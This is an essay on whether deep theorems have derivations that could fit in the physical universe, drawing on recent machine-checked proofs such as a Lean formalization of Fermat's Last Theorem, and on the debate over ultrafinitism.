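Proofs of deep theorems can be much shorter than these. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The table assumes 100 characters per line for the Lean proofs.

| Theorem | Year of the checked proof | Size | Approximate bits |
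|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | 2016 | 200 terabytes | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| Schur number five | 2017 | 2.18 petabytes, compressed | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| Empty hexagon | 2024 | 180 terabytes | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | 13 million lines | 10^10 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | 17 million lines | 1.4 × 10^10 |

Lloyd estimates that the matter and radiation in the observable universe could store 10^90 bits, enough for more than 10^73 copies of the Schur proof. One copy would fit in about two micrograms of matter at one bit per atomic nucleus, as in Lloyd's cooler one-kilogram computer.

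The number of operations is also far below the physical limit. Finding and checking the Schur proof took about 50 processor-years, or roughly 4 × 10^18 clock cycles. Even if every cycle involved ten billion elementary operations, the total would be about 4 × 10^28.

A checker doesn't need to store a whole proof at once. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the triples result, using a formally verified program. The proof filled 389 terabytes in the program's more detailed format, but the program used at most 67 megabytes of working memory. The check took 2,608 processor-days.

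More computation can also replace storage. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that lists the cases they used. With this file, anyone can regenerate the 200-terabyte proof in about 13,000 processor-hours.

Heule suspects that the six-colour version of the Schur problem may be beyond any computational method. The numbers up to 537 can be coloured with six colours in about 10^418 ways, but this doesn't show that a proof would be too long, since the triples problem has far more colourings and its proof fits on ordinary disks.

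Heule and colleagues also conjecture that, for any number of colours, valid colourings of the kind in the triples problem eventually become impossible. They suggest only that it is conceivable that this is true and has a proof for each number of colours, but that the proofs grow so quickly that ZFC cannot prove the general statement.

### Pelc's argument from the length of derivations

The philosopher Jody Azzouni argued in 2004 that an ordinary mathematical proof "indicates" a derivation that a machine could check. He thought this explained why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are correct. Pelc replies in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) that derivations cannot give us any confidence in deep theorems, because nobody can show that their derivations would fit in the universe.

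Pelc objects to Azzouni only about the length of derivations, and accepts that a derivation would be convincing if we had one. He imagines a world in which every published theorem has a derivation of at most 1,000 steps, which may cite earlier theorems. Journals in this world run each derivation through a checker, and an archive numbers each accepted theorem so that later authors can cite it. Pelc thinks this would make us more confident in theorems, especially obscure ones with long proofs. In this he disagrees with the mathematician Yehuda Rav, who thought a computer's approval would show only that someone had done the formalization correctly.

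He defines L(T) as the number of steps in the shortest ZFC derivation of a theorem T. He then defines a limit on the number of steps that anyone could ever record or check:

M = P × τ/t_P

Here P is the number of elementary particles in the observable universe, τ is the time until the universe reaches maximum entropy and can no longer process information, and t_P is the Planck time. In the formula, each particle can handle one step per Planck time until then.

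Pelc doesn't calculate M. With 10^80 particles and 10^100 years, it would be about 10^230. This is much larger than the cosmic budget because Pelc ignores the energy that each step needs. He exaggerates on purpose, so that a derivation of more than M steps is clearly out of reach.

Pelc calls a theorem "reachable" if L(T) is at most M. His test case is Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody had given an upper bound on the length of its shortest derivation, so nobody had shown that it was reachable, though Pelc does not claim that it is unreachable. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to gain confidence from a derivation. Since nobody had shown that a machine could ever check a derivation of this theorem, he concludes that nobody could gain confidence from one "in the present state of knowledge".

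This overstates the importance of lacking an exact bound. Suppose that Wiles's proof and everything it relies on filled a million pages of 4,000 symbols each. Every symbol would have to expand into more than 10^220 steps before the derivation exceeded M. Expanding definitions can produce surprisingly long expressions, but even Bourbaki's definition of the number 1 expands to only about 10^54 symbols. Mathematicians therefore had good reason to think that Fermat's Last Theorem was reachable, even without a proof that it was.

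### The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 provided much stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents completed it in about 11 days. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote no other Lean code and no mathematics.

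The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which resembles Pelc's imaginary archive. Each entry states one theorem, and the platform checks its proof against the statements of the other theorems it uses. The final proof contains 29,511 of these theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas.

The platform checked entries one at a time, so the team later compiled the whole proof as a single project. A complete build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores. The result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

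This directly answers Pelc's objection to Azzouni. Pelc quotes Azzouni as allowing derivations in any system where a machine can recognize a proof, and Lean is such a system. Machines have now stored and checked a derivation of the theorem, so we no longer need to argue that they could.

The Lean proof is also much longer than it needs to be. In its proof files, about two in five theorem statements repeat statements from other files, and about a fifth of the lines are copies of declarations found elsewhere.

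But 13 million lines of Lean is not a bound on L(T), because Pelc counted steps in ZFC. Lean's logic makes stronger assumptions than ZFC, and a short Lean definition may stand for a very long expression in the language of set theory. Lean's rules also allow it to accept two expressions as equal because they compute to the same result, even if writing out the calculation in ZFC would take millions of steps.

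We can avoid most of these differences by describing what the computer does instead of translating the proof. At three billion cycles per second, the 96 cores together run about 6 × 10^15 clock cycles during a complete build. The machine has 512 gibibytes of memory, or about 4 × 10^12 bits. A ZFC derivation could describe every bit of that memory after every cycle and justify each change. Even at 1,000 steps per bit per cycle, the derivation would need only about 3 × 10^31 steps to establish that Lean accepts the proof.

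To conclude from the proof Lean accepted that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, we only need to assume that Lean's logic is consistent. If the theorem were false, there would be a counterexample, which Lean could check by arithmetic. Lean could then prove both the theorem and its negation, so its logic would be inconsistent.

Lean's logic is consistent if and only if, for every whole number n, ZFC remains consistent when we add an axiom stating that there are n strongly inaccessible cardinals. Fermat's Last Theorem therefore has a derivation of roughly 10^32 steps or fewer from ZFC and one extra axiom, which states that all of these extended theories are consistent. This assumes that deriving the equivalence between their consistency and that of Lean's logic does not take astronomically many steps, which seems safe because the published proof is of ordinary length. The estimate is rough, but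 it is nearly 200 orders of magnitude below M.

The estimate does not apply to ZFC alone, so someone who insists on Pelc's exact definition could say that L(T) still has no proven bound. But Pelc treats ZFC only as an example and would accept any normally used system whose axioms people find intuitively obvious. Some people do not find it obvious that inaccessible cardinals are consistent with ZFC, though this disagreement is about which axioms to trust and does not depend on the size of the universe.

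Pelc also applies his argument to deep theorems in general. The classification of finite simple groups, which describes the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, has a proof of about ten thousand journal pages. At the ratio for Wiles's paper, roughly 100,000 lines of Lean per page, a formal proof would have about a billion lines. This is an extrapolation, but the proof would exceed the cosmic budget only if the estimate were too low by an enormous factor.

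### Why mathematicians believe theorems

Mathematicians trusted Wiles's proof for about thirty years before anyone formalized it, so the formalization does not show that Azzouni was right about why mathematicians agree. Pelc attributes such trust to a social process in which many people check, use and discuss a result.

He illustrates this with imaginary bets of $10,000. He would bet on the Riemann mapping theorem, an old result whose proof he has never read, because so many specialists have used it. He would not bet on a result he had just written down himself, because referees often find mistakes. This seems a fair description of how mathematicians came to trust Wiles's proof. Reviewers found a serious gap in the first version in 1993, and Wiles took about a year to repair it.

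Mathematicians who accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone understood it based their confidence almost entirely on the derivation. Pelc had thought this impossible for a deep theorem.

The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł complained to Quanta Magazine that the Lean proof did not answer the question "why?" Pelc could agree, because he distinguishes between being convinced that a theorem is true and learning something from its proof, and the Lean proof provided only the conviction.

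### Can we trust the checkers?

Pelc lists five things we have to trust when a program accepts a derivation: the axioms, the rules of inference, the program, the hardware, and the person who reports the result. For proofs like the colouring ones, we also have to trust that the logical formula expresses the original question. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) notes that nobody can formally guarantee this. But people can inspect the program that writes the formula. For the triples problem, that program has only 19 lines.

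In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported a bug that let Lean accept a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its report, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, explains that Lean can evaluate an expression by following its definitions or by running faster compiled code. For one text-handling function, the two methods gave different results when the input included an extremely large number. This difference produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

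The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small central program that checks derivations. The false proof also needed an extra axiom that makes Lean accept the compiled code's results, and this axiom appears when a user lists what the theorem depends on. Claude's proof does not use it. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement within five days.

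A bug in the kernel would be more serious, and the best protection is a separately written checker. Anthropic ran Claude's proof through nanoda, a version of the kernel that other programmers wrote in a different language, and nanoda accepted every declaration. A false proof would have to exploit errors in both programs to pass. Running a second kernel would not help if Lean's logic were inconsistent, because both programs apply the same rules.

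Checkers also limit the harm careless authors can do. During the Fermat project, one Claude agent approved a lemma that was false as stated, and another agent later found a counterexample. The mistake could have wasted time, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of the lemma unless Lean itself had a fault.

Pelc thinks hardware faults are a minor worry, since we already trust computers in medical equipment and flight control. A random fault would matter only if it made the checker accept a wrong step, and a second run on another machine would be very unlikely to repeat the error. Anyone with enough processors can recheck Fermat's Last Theorem in an afternoon. But a derivation that took all the computation available in the universe to check could not be checked twice, so the longest derivation we could reliably verify must be shorter than the longest one we could check once.

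### What long-open problems tell us

People sometimes suspect that a problem left open for decades has no proof, as the computer scientist Donald Knuth suggested of Goldbach's conjecture. Granville calls such suggestions "hubris", because not having understood something yet doesn't mean we never will. He added in 2023 that similar claims about the Riemann hypothesis had nothing of substance to support them, and the hypothesis was proved three years later.

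Many other famous problems were resolved at about the same time. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

OpenAI released 372 results in one day in October. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to approximately solve optimization problems. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

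Some of these problems stayed open for reasons unrelated to the length of their proofs. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that experts probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. She thinks they would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one. A longer search for a proof would not have helped, because the conjecture was false.

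Another problem was whether every network with no critical links has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Scientific American reports that the AI-generated proof needed surprisingly few new ideas and mostly combined methods that people had already tried.

Computer searches can fail for similar reasons. One problem is to determine whether the rankings of five voters can produce every possible pattern of majority preferences among a given number of options. For a particularly balanced pattern with 23 options, a general-purpose program ran for six weeks without finding an answer. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) proved that five voters cannot produce this pattern, using a search that exploited the pattern's symmetries and took 22 hours on a laptop. The six-week search failed because of its method, not because the problem needed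 an enormous computation.

The record of checked proofs includes only those short enough for someone to find. Researchers also choose problems they expect to finish. Heule and colleagues first estimated that the triples problem would take 300,000 processor-hours, and improved their method before running it in full. An interesting theorem with no proof shorter than 10^130 symbols would remain an open problem.

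A third of the top 100 open problems were recently solved within six months. This makes it less likely that most famous open problems are physically out of reach, but it is weak evidence about any particular problem that remains, and even weaker evidence about mathematical statements in general. Mathematicians tend to discuss problems they hope to understand, and these may have unusually short proofs.

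## Whether numbers beyond physical reach exist

Ultrafinitists think that very large finite numbers do not exist, or that questions about them have no definite answers. Some of them appeal to physics. If dark energy is constant, the cosmological horizon limits any one computation to about 10^122 bits, and by the counting argument almost every number below 10^(10^122) has no name that would fit in that many bits. It follows that nobody could ever write those numbers down. To conclude that they do not exist, we need the further premise that a number exists only if someone could represent it in practice.

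The best-known argument for this premise comes from Michael Dummett's *Wang's Paradox* (1975), although Dummett rejected ultrafinitism. He starts from constructivism, the view that mathematical statements get their meaning from constructions and proofs we can carry out. Constructivists argue that we learn mathematical language through training in its use, and that no training could give us an idea of truth that goes beyond what we can prove. But they also accept constructions that are possible only "in principle", however long they would take. Ultrafinitists reply that nobody has been trained on constructions too long to carry out, either. If the argument works against people who believe in truths beyond proof, it seems to work against constructivists too.

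Even with this premise, which numbers exist depends on the notation. Dummett points out that nobody can write out 10^(10^10) as a decimal numeral, so it is not a number if numbers must have decimal numerals. If we also allow exponents, it is a number, but most of the numbers that should come before it are missing. There would then be a number n with fewer than n numbers below it.

### Who doubts large numbers?

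The logician Paul Bernays raised the possibility of an ultrafinitist view in 1935, though he was not an ultrafinitist himself. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) cites his example of 67^(257^729), which has about 10^1757 digits. Bernays thought this number had no concrete meaning for actual human calculation.

Alexander Yessenin-Volpin, a Soviet mathematician, called a number feasible if it is possible to count up to it. Haniková (2026), in *Vopěnka's Alternative Set Theory as a framework for feasible numbers*, quotes his claims that 0 is feasible, that n + 1 is feasible whenever n is, and that 10^12 is not. (Counting to 10^12 at one number per second would take nearly 32,000 years.) He also rejected the assumption that there is only one series of natural numbers. In his view, the feasible numbers were one series, and a longer one could include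 10^12.

*A Potentialist Conception of Ultrafinitism* (Hamkins, 2025) reproduces the logician Harvey Friedman's account of asking Yessenin-Volpin where the numbers stop being real in the list 2^1, 2^2, 2^3 and so on up to 2^100. Yessenin-Volpin asked him to be more specific, so Friedman began by asking whether 2^1 was real. Yessenin-Volpin said yes almost at once. He said yes to 2^2 after a noticeable delay, and to 2^3 after a longer one. Friedman realized that Yessenin-Volpin would always say yes, but would take 2^100 times as long over 2^100 as over 2^1. If the first answer took a second, the last would take about three trillion times the present age of the universe.

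Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, did not accept that exponentiation always produces a number. Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?* (2026) recounts how he woke one morning in 1976 and lost his faith in an infinite world of numbers. He came to think the principle of induction was circular, because it is used to make claims about numbers that nobody has yet shown to exist.

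Without induction, it is hard to show that the sum of two numbers we can count to is another such number. Nelson got around this by restricting which numbers he used. Suppose we trust 0, and trust x + 1 whenever we trust x. Call x good if y + x is trusted for every trusted y. If x and z are good, then x + z is good too, because y + (x + z) = (y + x) + z. So if we keep only the good numbers, adding any two gives another good number. A similar step gives numbers that we can also multiply without leaving the set. But this method relies on the associative law, which fails for powers, since (2^3)^2 is 64 and 2^(3^2) is 512. Nelson could therefore accept 100 and 1,000 without accepting 100^1000.

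In September 2011 (Quanta Magazine gives the year as 2003), Nelson announced a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The proof relied on Chaitin's theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. Nelson withdrew it within days, after Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error. Computer scientists still use systems related to his weak systems of arithmetic to study what can be proved using efficient algorithms.

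Doron Zeilberger, a combinatorialist at Rutgers University, thinks there is a largest number. He wants to replace the continuous number line with a "discrete necklace" of closely spaced values, and differential equations with difference equations. One of the numbers he doubts is Skewes' number, e^(e^(e^79)), which comes from the study of primes. Hamkins notes that nobody knows whether it is an integer. Finding out by calculation would require roughly 10^(10^34) digits. But Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, implies that it is not an integer, so a proof might settle the question without calculating any digits. The difficulty of calculating Skewes' number is therefore poor evidence that the question has no answer.

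The usual objection to a largest number N is that we can add 1 to it. Van Bendegem (1999), in *Why the Largest Number Imaginable Is Still a Finite Number*, puts it as a dilemma: if I can imagine N, I can imagine N + 1, and if I cannot imagine N, it is unclear how I can claim anything about it. Van Bendegem has also developed a geometry in which points and lines have width.

In *A Finitist's Manifesto*, Lenchner (2020) supposes that a number N fills all the storage in the universe, even in the most compact notation possible, leaving no room to write "N + 1". Lenchner accepts that proofs by induction hold for all practical values, but doubts that they hold beyond N.

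This shows that nobody could mention N + 1 individually. But the short statement that every number has a successor covers N without naming it. Anyone who rejects this statement has to say why addition stops at N, and anyone who accepts it has to explain how the numbers can run out. Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, think that rejecting it would cripple mathematics and accepting it leads to a paradox.

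### Wang's paradox

Dummett named the paradox after an article by the logician Hao Wang. It goes:

- Zero counts as small.
- Adding 1 to a small number always gives another small number.
- So all numbers are small.

This is a version of the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap. If "small" means "possible to write down in practice", both premises look true, but the conclusion is false.

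We can reach the absurd conclusion that a large number is small without using induction. From "0 is small" and "if 0 is small, 1 is small" we can infer that 1 is small, and so on up to any number we like. An ultrafinitist can reply that for a large number this argument has too many steps for anyone to follow, and so proves nothing.

Dummett tried to block that reply. He called a number apodictic if we can follow a proof with that many steps. Suppose M is slightly too large to be apodictic, but M − 100 is apodictic. Let "n is small" mean that n + 100 is apodictic. Then 0 is small, and adding 1 to a small number always seems to give another small number. After M − 100 steps we conclude that M − 100 is small, which means that M is apodictic. That contradicts our choice of M, and this time the proof is short enough to follow because M − 100 is apodictic.

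Yessenin-Volpin's feasible numbers must have no last member and yet all stay below some limit. Dummett compared them to the heartbeats in a childhood. One heartbeat never turns a child into an adult, so childhood seems to have no last heartbeat, but it certainly has fewer than 2.5 billion. Dummett concluded that no such collection exists, because the rules for using vague words like "small" contradict each other, and that ultrafinitism is therefore "untenable". The same reasoning led him to say that words such as "red" make ordinary language inconsistent. That consequence is hard to accept, which is a good reason to look for a mistake in his argument.

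Magidor (2007), in *Strict Finitism Refuted?*, finds two weak points. One is the premise that adding a step to a proof never makes it too long. Magidor compares this with piling sand on one side of a balance. One grain will eventually tip it, though it is hard to believe that any single grain will. Our reading speed and lifespan likewise limit the length of proof we can follow, even if nobody can say exactly where the limit is.

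Her other objection concerns the number 100. Dummett said that anyone who doubted his choice could use a larger number k instead. But k must be apodictic, or 0 will not be small and the argument cannot start. Suppose we are sure we can follow proofs of a million steps, sure we cannot follow proofs of a trillion, and unsure about the lengths in between. Two numbers we know to be apodictic then add up to at most two million, so they cannot give us an M that we know is not apodictic.

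Doubling a million 20 times gives more than a trillion, so one of the doublings must have crossed the boundary. Magidor replies that ultrafinitists, like other constructivists, accept a claim that something exists only when someone can produce an example, and nobody can say which doubling crossed the boundary. Montesano Montessori, in *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism*, judges that some of Magidor's arguments fail but that she ultimately leaves Dummett without a good reply.

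Crispin Wright also rejects Dummett's diagnosis. In *Wang's Paradox* (2007), a chapter named after Dummett's paper, he argues that competent speakers use vague words in an "unprincipled" way, reacting to each case as it comes instead of applying a general rule. If so, no rule requires us to call n + 1 small because we called n small, and the paradox does not show that our rules conflict.

Magidor's comparison with the balance suits an ultrafinitist who relies on physics. A memory of fixed size has a largest number it can hold in binary, and adding 1 to that number fails, so such a person can reject the second premise. Yessenin-Volpin could not, because he insisted that feasible numbers always have feasible successors. In *Strict Finitism and the Happy Sorites*, Magidor (2012) calls an argument of this sort with true premises and a false conclusion a "happy sorites".

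### A contradiction too long to find

In 1971, Rohit Parikh formalized Yessenin-Volpin's position by adding the word "feasible" to Peano arithmetic, with axioms under which 0 is feasible, successors, sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible, and a certain huge number is not. The induction axioms do not apply to formulas containing the new word. The theory is inconsistent, because starting from 0 and applying the successor axiom enough times proves that the huge number is feasible. But Parikh proved that if the number is large enough, every derivation of a contradiction is too long for anyone to write.

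According to *Ultrafinitism*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Parikh's limit was a tower of 2^1000 twos, and a tower of 1,000 twos would be too low because the lemmas described earlier could prove it feasible. Each new property in those lemmas makes it possible to reach a number one exponential higher, so the proof for 1,000 twos would take about 1,000 rounds, which is tedious but possible. A tower of 2^1000 twos would take about 10^301 rounds, too many to record in a memory of 10^122 bits.

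Physical limits are far too low for Parikh's method. If we declared 2^(10^122) infeasible, we could derive a contradiction in a few rounds. Theories with a lower limit therefore have to restrict logic as well as arithmetic. If they ban lemmas, for example, a proof that 2^100 is feasible needs about 10^30 lines.

Hamkins heard several proposals of this kind at a conference in 2025 and finds them circular, because stating such a theory requires already knowing which proofs are feasible. But he admits that the complaint applies to ordinary arithmetic too. When logicians describe Peano arithmetic, they talk about all possible formulas and proofs, including a sum of 2^100 ones that nobody could write out, so they already assume large numbers when they set out the theory.

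Parikh's theorem shows that an ultrafinitist could reason forever in an inconsistent theory without meeting a contradiction, but not that the theory is true. Someone who doubts that enormous numbers exist might also hesitate to accept the theorem, because it compares the lengths of derivations that nobody could write.

### Hamkins and a largest number that can grow

The 2025 conference took place at Columbia University in April. The university's *Ultrafinitism* (2025) lists Parikh, Zeilberger, Wright, Hamkins, Haniková and the physicist Sean Carroll among the speakers, and announces a two-volume special issue of *Philosophia Mathematica*. By early December 2026 there was no sign of the issue, but Hamkins and Haniková had both released papers.

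Hamkins studies a theory with a largest number N, in which sums and products are undefined if they would exceed N. He shows that anyone who accepts such a theory can already describe larger numbers. Take N = 100. The largest number whose square exists is 10, so we can use 0 to 9 as digits and form five-digit strings. The usual school methods for adding and multiplying these strings never need a number above 100. The strings therefore behave like the numbers from 0 to 99,999, and the same axioms hold for them. If we repeat this with 99,999 as the largest number, the digits run from 0 to 315, and the five-digit strings represent numbers up to about 3 × 10^12.

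If we continue without end, we get an arithmetic in which every number has a successor and any two numbers have a sum and a product. Like Nelson's, its axioms do not guarantee that 2^n exists for every n. Hamkins concludes that there was never a good reason to stop at N.

An ultrafinitist who appeals to physics can answer that the universe lacks the memory for Hamkins's construction. Each digit takes half as many bits as N, so if N fills the available memory, a string of five digits needs two and a half times the memory that exists. Hamkins's construction requires only that the five digits exist as numbers, not that anyone can store them together. The answer works, but it makes the limit a fact about storage rather than addition.

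Hamkins suggests that ultrafinitists should become potentialists, who hold that the numbers never all exist together but that more could always come to exist. A potentialist says that every number could have a successor, rather than that every number has one. Yessenin-Volpin's slow answers fit this view well, because waiting longer always produced another number.

Hamkins also considers a version in which numbers do not come into existence in order. In it, a googolplex, 10^(10^100), comes into existence before most of the numbers below it, because it has a short name while most of them have about 10^100 digits with no pattern.

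### Feasible numbers in Vopěnka's set theory

In the 1970s, the Czech mathematician Petr Vopěnka developed a set theory in which every set is finite in the ordinary sense, but a collection inside a set need not be a set. One of his examples is the line of generations from an ape to Charles Darwin. The line has a first and a last member, but it seems to have no last ape.

In this theory, a number n counts as finite if every collection of numbers from 0 to n is a set. Adding 1 to a finite number always gives another finite number, but some numbers are larger than every finite number. This is very close to what Yessenin-Volpin wanted. The theory uses ordinary logic and is consistent if standard set theory is.

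Haniková asked whether these finite numbers could serve as his feasible numbers, and found that they fit only partly. Raising one of Vopěnka's finite numbers to the power of another gives a finite number, so a short proof shows that 10^12 is finite, and so is Bernays's 67^(257^729). The finite numbers also don't form the kind of collection that Dummett thought impossible, because no finite number bounds them from above. Any number larger than all of them is infinite by the theory's own definition. Haniková says this result has limited bearing on whether ultrafinitism is coherent, since she tried only one approach.

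Vopěnka mentioned a version in which the boundary would fall below a particular number we can name. Like Parikh's theory, this version would be inconsistent in ordinary logic, and Haniková knows of no study of it.

Walter Dean makes a related proposal in *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites* (2018). He interprets vague words using nonstandard models of arithmetic, which contain extra numbers larger than all the usual ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). The usual numbers then have an upper bound but no largest member. This keeps ordinary logic and avoids the sorites paradox. But if "feasible" means "being one of the usual numbers", 10^12 is also feasible in these models.

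The step-by-step argument shows that no theory can keep ordinary logic, be consistent, always let us add 1, and still exclude a number as small as 10^12. An ultrafinitist has to give up one of these.

### The rival views

In *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, Wright (2019) characterizes Platonists as believing that mathematics describes an abstract realm in which every statement is true or false, whether or not people can find out which. Like Deutsch, they separate what is true from what anyone can prove.

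Their best argument is about calculations nobody has done. The rules of multiplication determine every digit of N = 2^(2^1000), including those near the middle, and any two computers large enough to follow the rules correctly would get the same digits. It is hard to see how a shortage of memory could leave one of those digits without a value.

An ultrafinitist can reply that these computers cannot exist, and that our experience of agreement comes only from calculations that someone has carried out. But we do not doubt that every pair of thousand-digit numbers has a definite product, even though most pairs have never been multiplied. The ultrafinitist needs to explain why this confidence should not extend to calculations that are physically impossible. Platonists, in turn, must explain how physical creatures learn about an abstract realm.

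Potentialists avoid completed infinite collections without losing any ordinary arithmetic. Hamkins describes a way to translate every statement about the whole series of natural numbers into one about which numbers could exist, so that the translation is true exactly when the original is. He takes this as a sign that such potentialists differ little from people who accept the whole series. If "could" means "physically could", potentialism has the same limits as ultrafinitism. If it means only that nothing in mathematics rules those numbers out, the size of the universe is irrelevant.

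Gorbow and Linnebo look for a middle position. They count a construction as possible in practice if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. Every number then has a successor, and the paradox does not arise. They also require proofs to meet this standard, and adopt a system of arithmetic that Sam Buss designed to match it. But what the system counts as possible need not fit in the universe. One of its basic operations turns x and y into 2 raised to the product of their lengths in binary. If we start with 2 for both x and y, and use each result as both inputs to the next step, we pass 2^(2^1000) after ten steps.

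Formalists think that mathematics consists of rules for manipulating symbols. On this view, "2^(2^1000)" doesn't have to stand for an object. It is as legitimate as "7" because it is a short expression that we can use by following the rules for powers. Hamkins points out that someone can deny that any numbers exist without being an ultrafinitist, because ultrafinitists treat small and large numbers differently.

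Formalism offers an appealing explanation of why mathematicians can work easily with numbers that nobody could write out, but it has difficulty with claims about proof length. A formalist who says that a theorem has no derivation shorter than 10^130 symbols is talking about strings that could never exist physically. Either those strings are abstract objects, which brings back the platonist's problem, or the claim means only that nobody will ever produce a shorter derivation. Ultrafinitists would have to read many theorems about proof length in the same restricted way.

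### Does physics support ultrafinitism?

The physical limits on computation support ultrafinitism less than its proponents might hope. In a talk at Columbia, Carroll asked whether the universe is infinite or "merely quite large", and Quanta Magazine reports that ultrafinitists were delighted with challenges to infinity from physics.

Physicists derive the limits with the mathematics that ultrafinitists reject. Lenchner acknowledges that general relativity and quantum mechanics both rest on it. If that mathematics is meaningless, we seem to have no reason to believe the figure of 10^122 bits.

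Ultrafinitists can answer that they are only deriving consequences from their opponents' beliefs. This reply is weak, because a platonist can accept the limit on memory and still deny that numbers need memory to exist.

A better answer is that the infinite mathematics is a convenience. For example, the proof of the Margolus–Levitin bound uses the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) for every x ≥ 0. The inequality is obvious above x = 4.2, since the right-hand side is then less than −1. For smaller x, we could check it at finitely many closely spaced points, with a margin of error too small to affect the bound in practice. Zeilberger thinks that all of calculus can be rebuilt this way, though he concedes that the work is hard. Nobody has done it for all the physics behind the horizon's entropy, so this answer partly depends on work that hasn't been done.

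Carroll also objects that physics has not shown that the universe is finite. He thinks that the burden of proof is on those who doubt infinity, and that it would be hard to remain an ultrafinitist if the physical world contained infinities. But if the universe were finite, set theorists could carry on as before and say that mathematics need not describe the physical world.

The ultrafinitist can reply to Carroll that the total size of the universe does not matter, because with constant dark energy the horizon limits what any observer could ever use, even if space is infinite. Yessenin-Volpin's reasons did not depend on cosmology, since nobody who lives for less than a century can count to 10^12. This reply seems fair, but it makes which numbers exist depend on either dark energy or human biology.

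Gorbow and Linnebo object to this sort of dependence because it would make which numbers count as small depend on facts particular to us and our surroundings. Suppose a number exists only if its binary form fits inside the cosmological horizon. Halving the density of dark energy would double the available memory and roughly square the largest number. The number 3^(10^122) needs about 1.6 × 10^122 bits, so it would exist in the universe with less dark energy but not in ours. Measurements of distant galaxies, which already give some reason to doubt that dark energy is constant, would bear on whether this number exists.

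Ultrafinitists can say that the boundary was always vague, so a change in dark energy does not move a sharp line. That helps only with small changes, because if the density of dark energy fell by a factor of a million, some numbers that were clearly out of reach would be clearly within reach.

They can also accept that the existence of some numbers is contingent while insisting that arithmetic is not. Hamkins's work supports this position. When a theory with a largest number is extended to one with a larger maximum, old sums and products keep their values, and all the extensions agree about the basic properties of the new numbers, such as whether they are prime. A universe with more memory would therefore contain more numbers, but 7 + 5 would still be 12.

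This is the best reply available, but it concedes a lot. If the answer to whether 3^(10^122) + 2 is prime is the same in every possible extension, the question seems to have an answer already, even in a universe where nobody could write the number down. An ultrafinitist could avoid this by denying that the larger universes are possible in any sense. But cosmologists routinely calculate what would happen in a universe with less dark energy, and nothing in their equations suggests that arithmetic would be different there.
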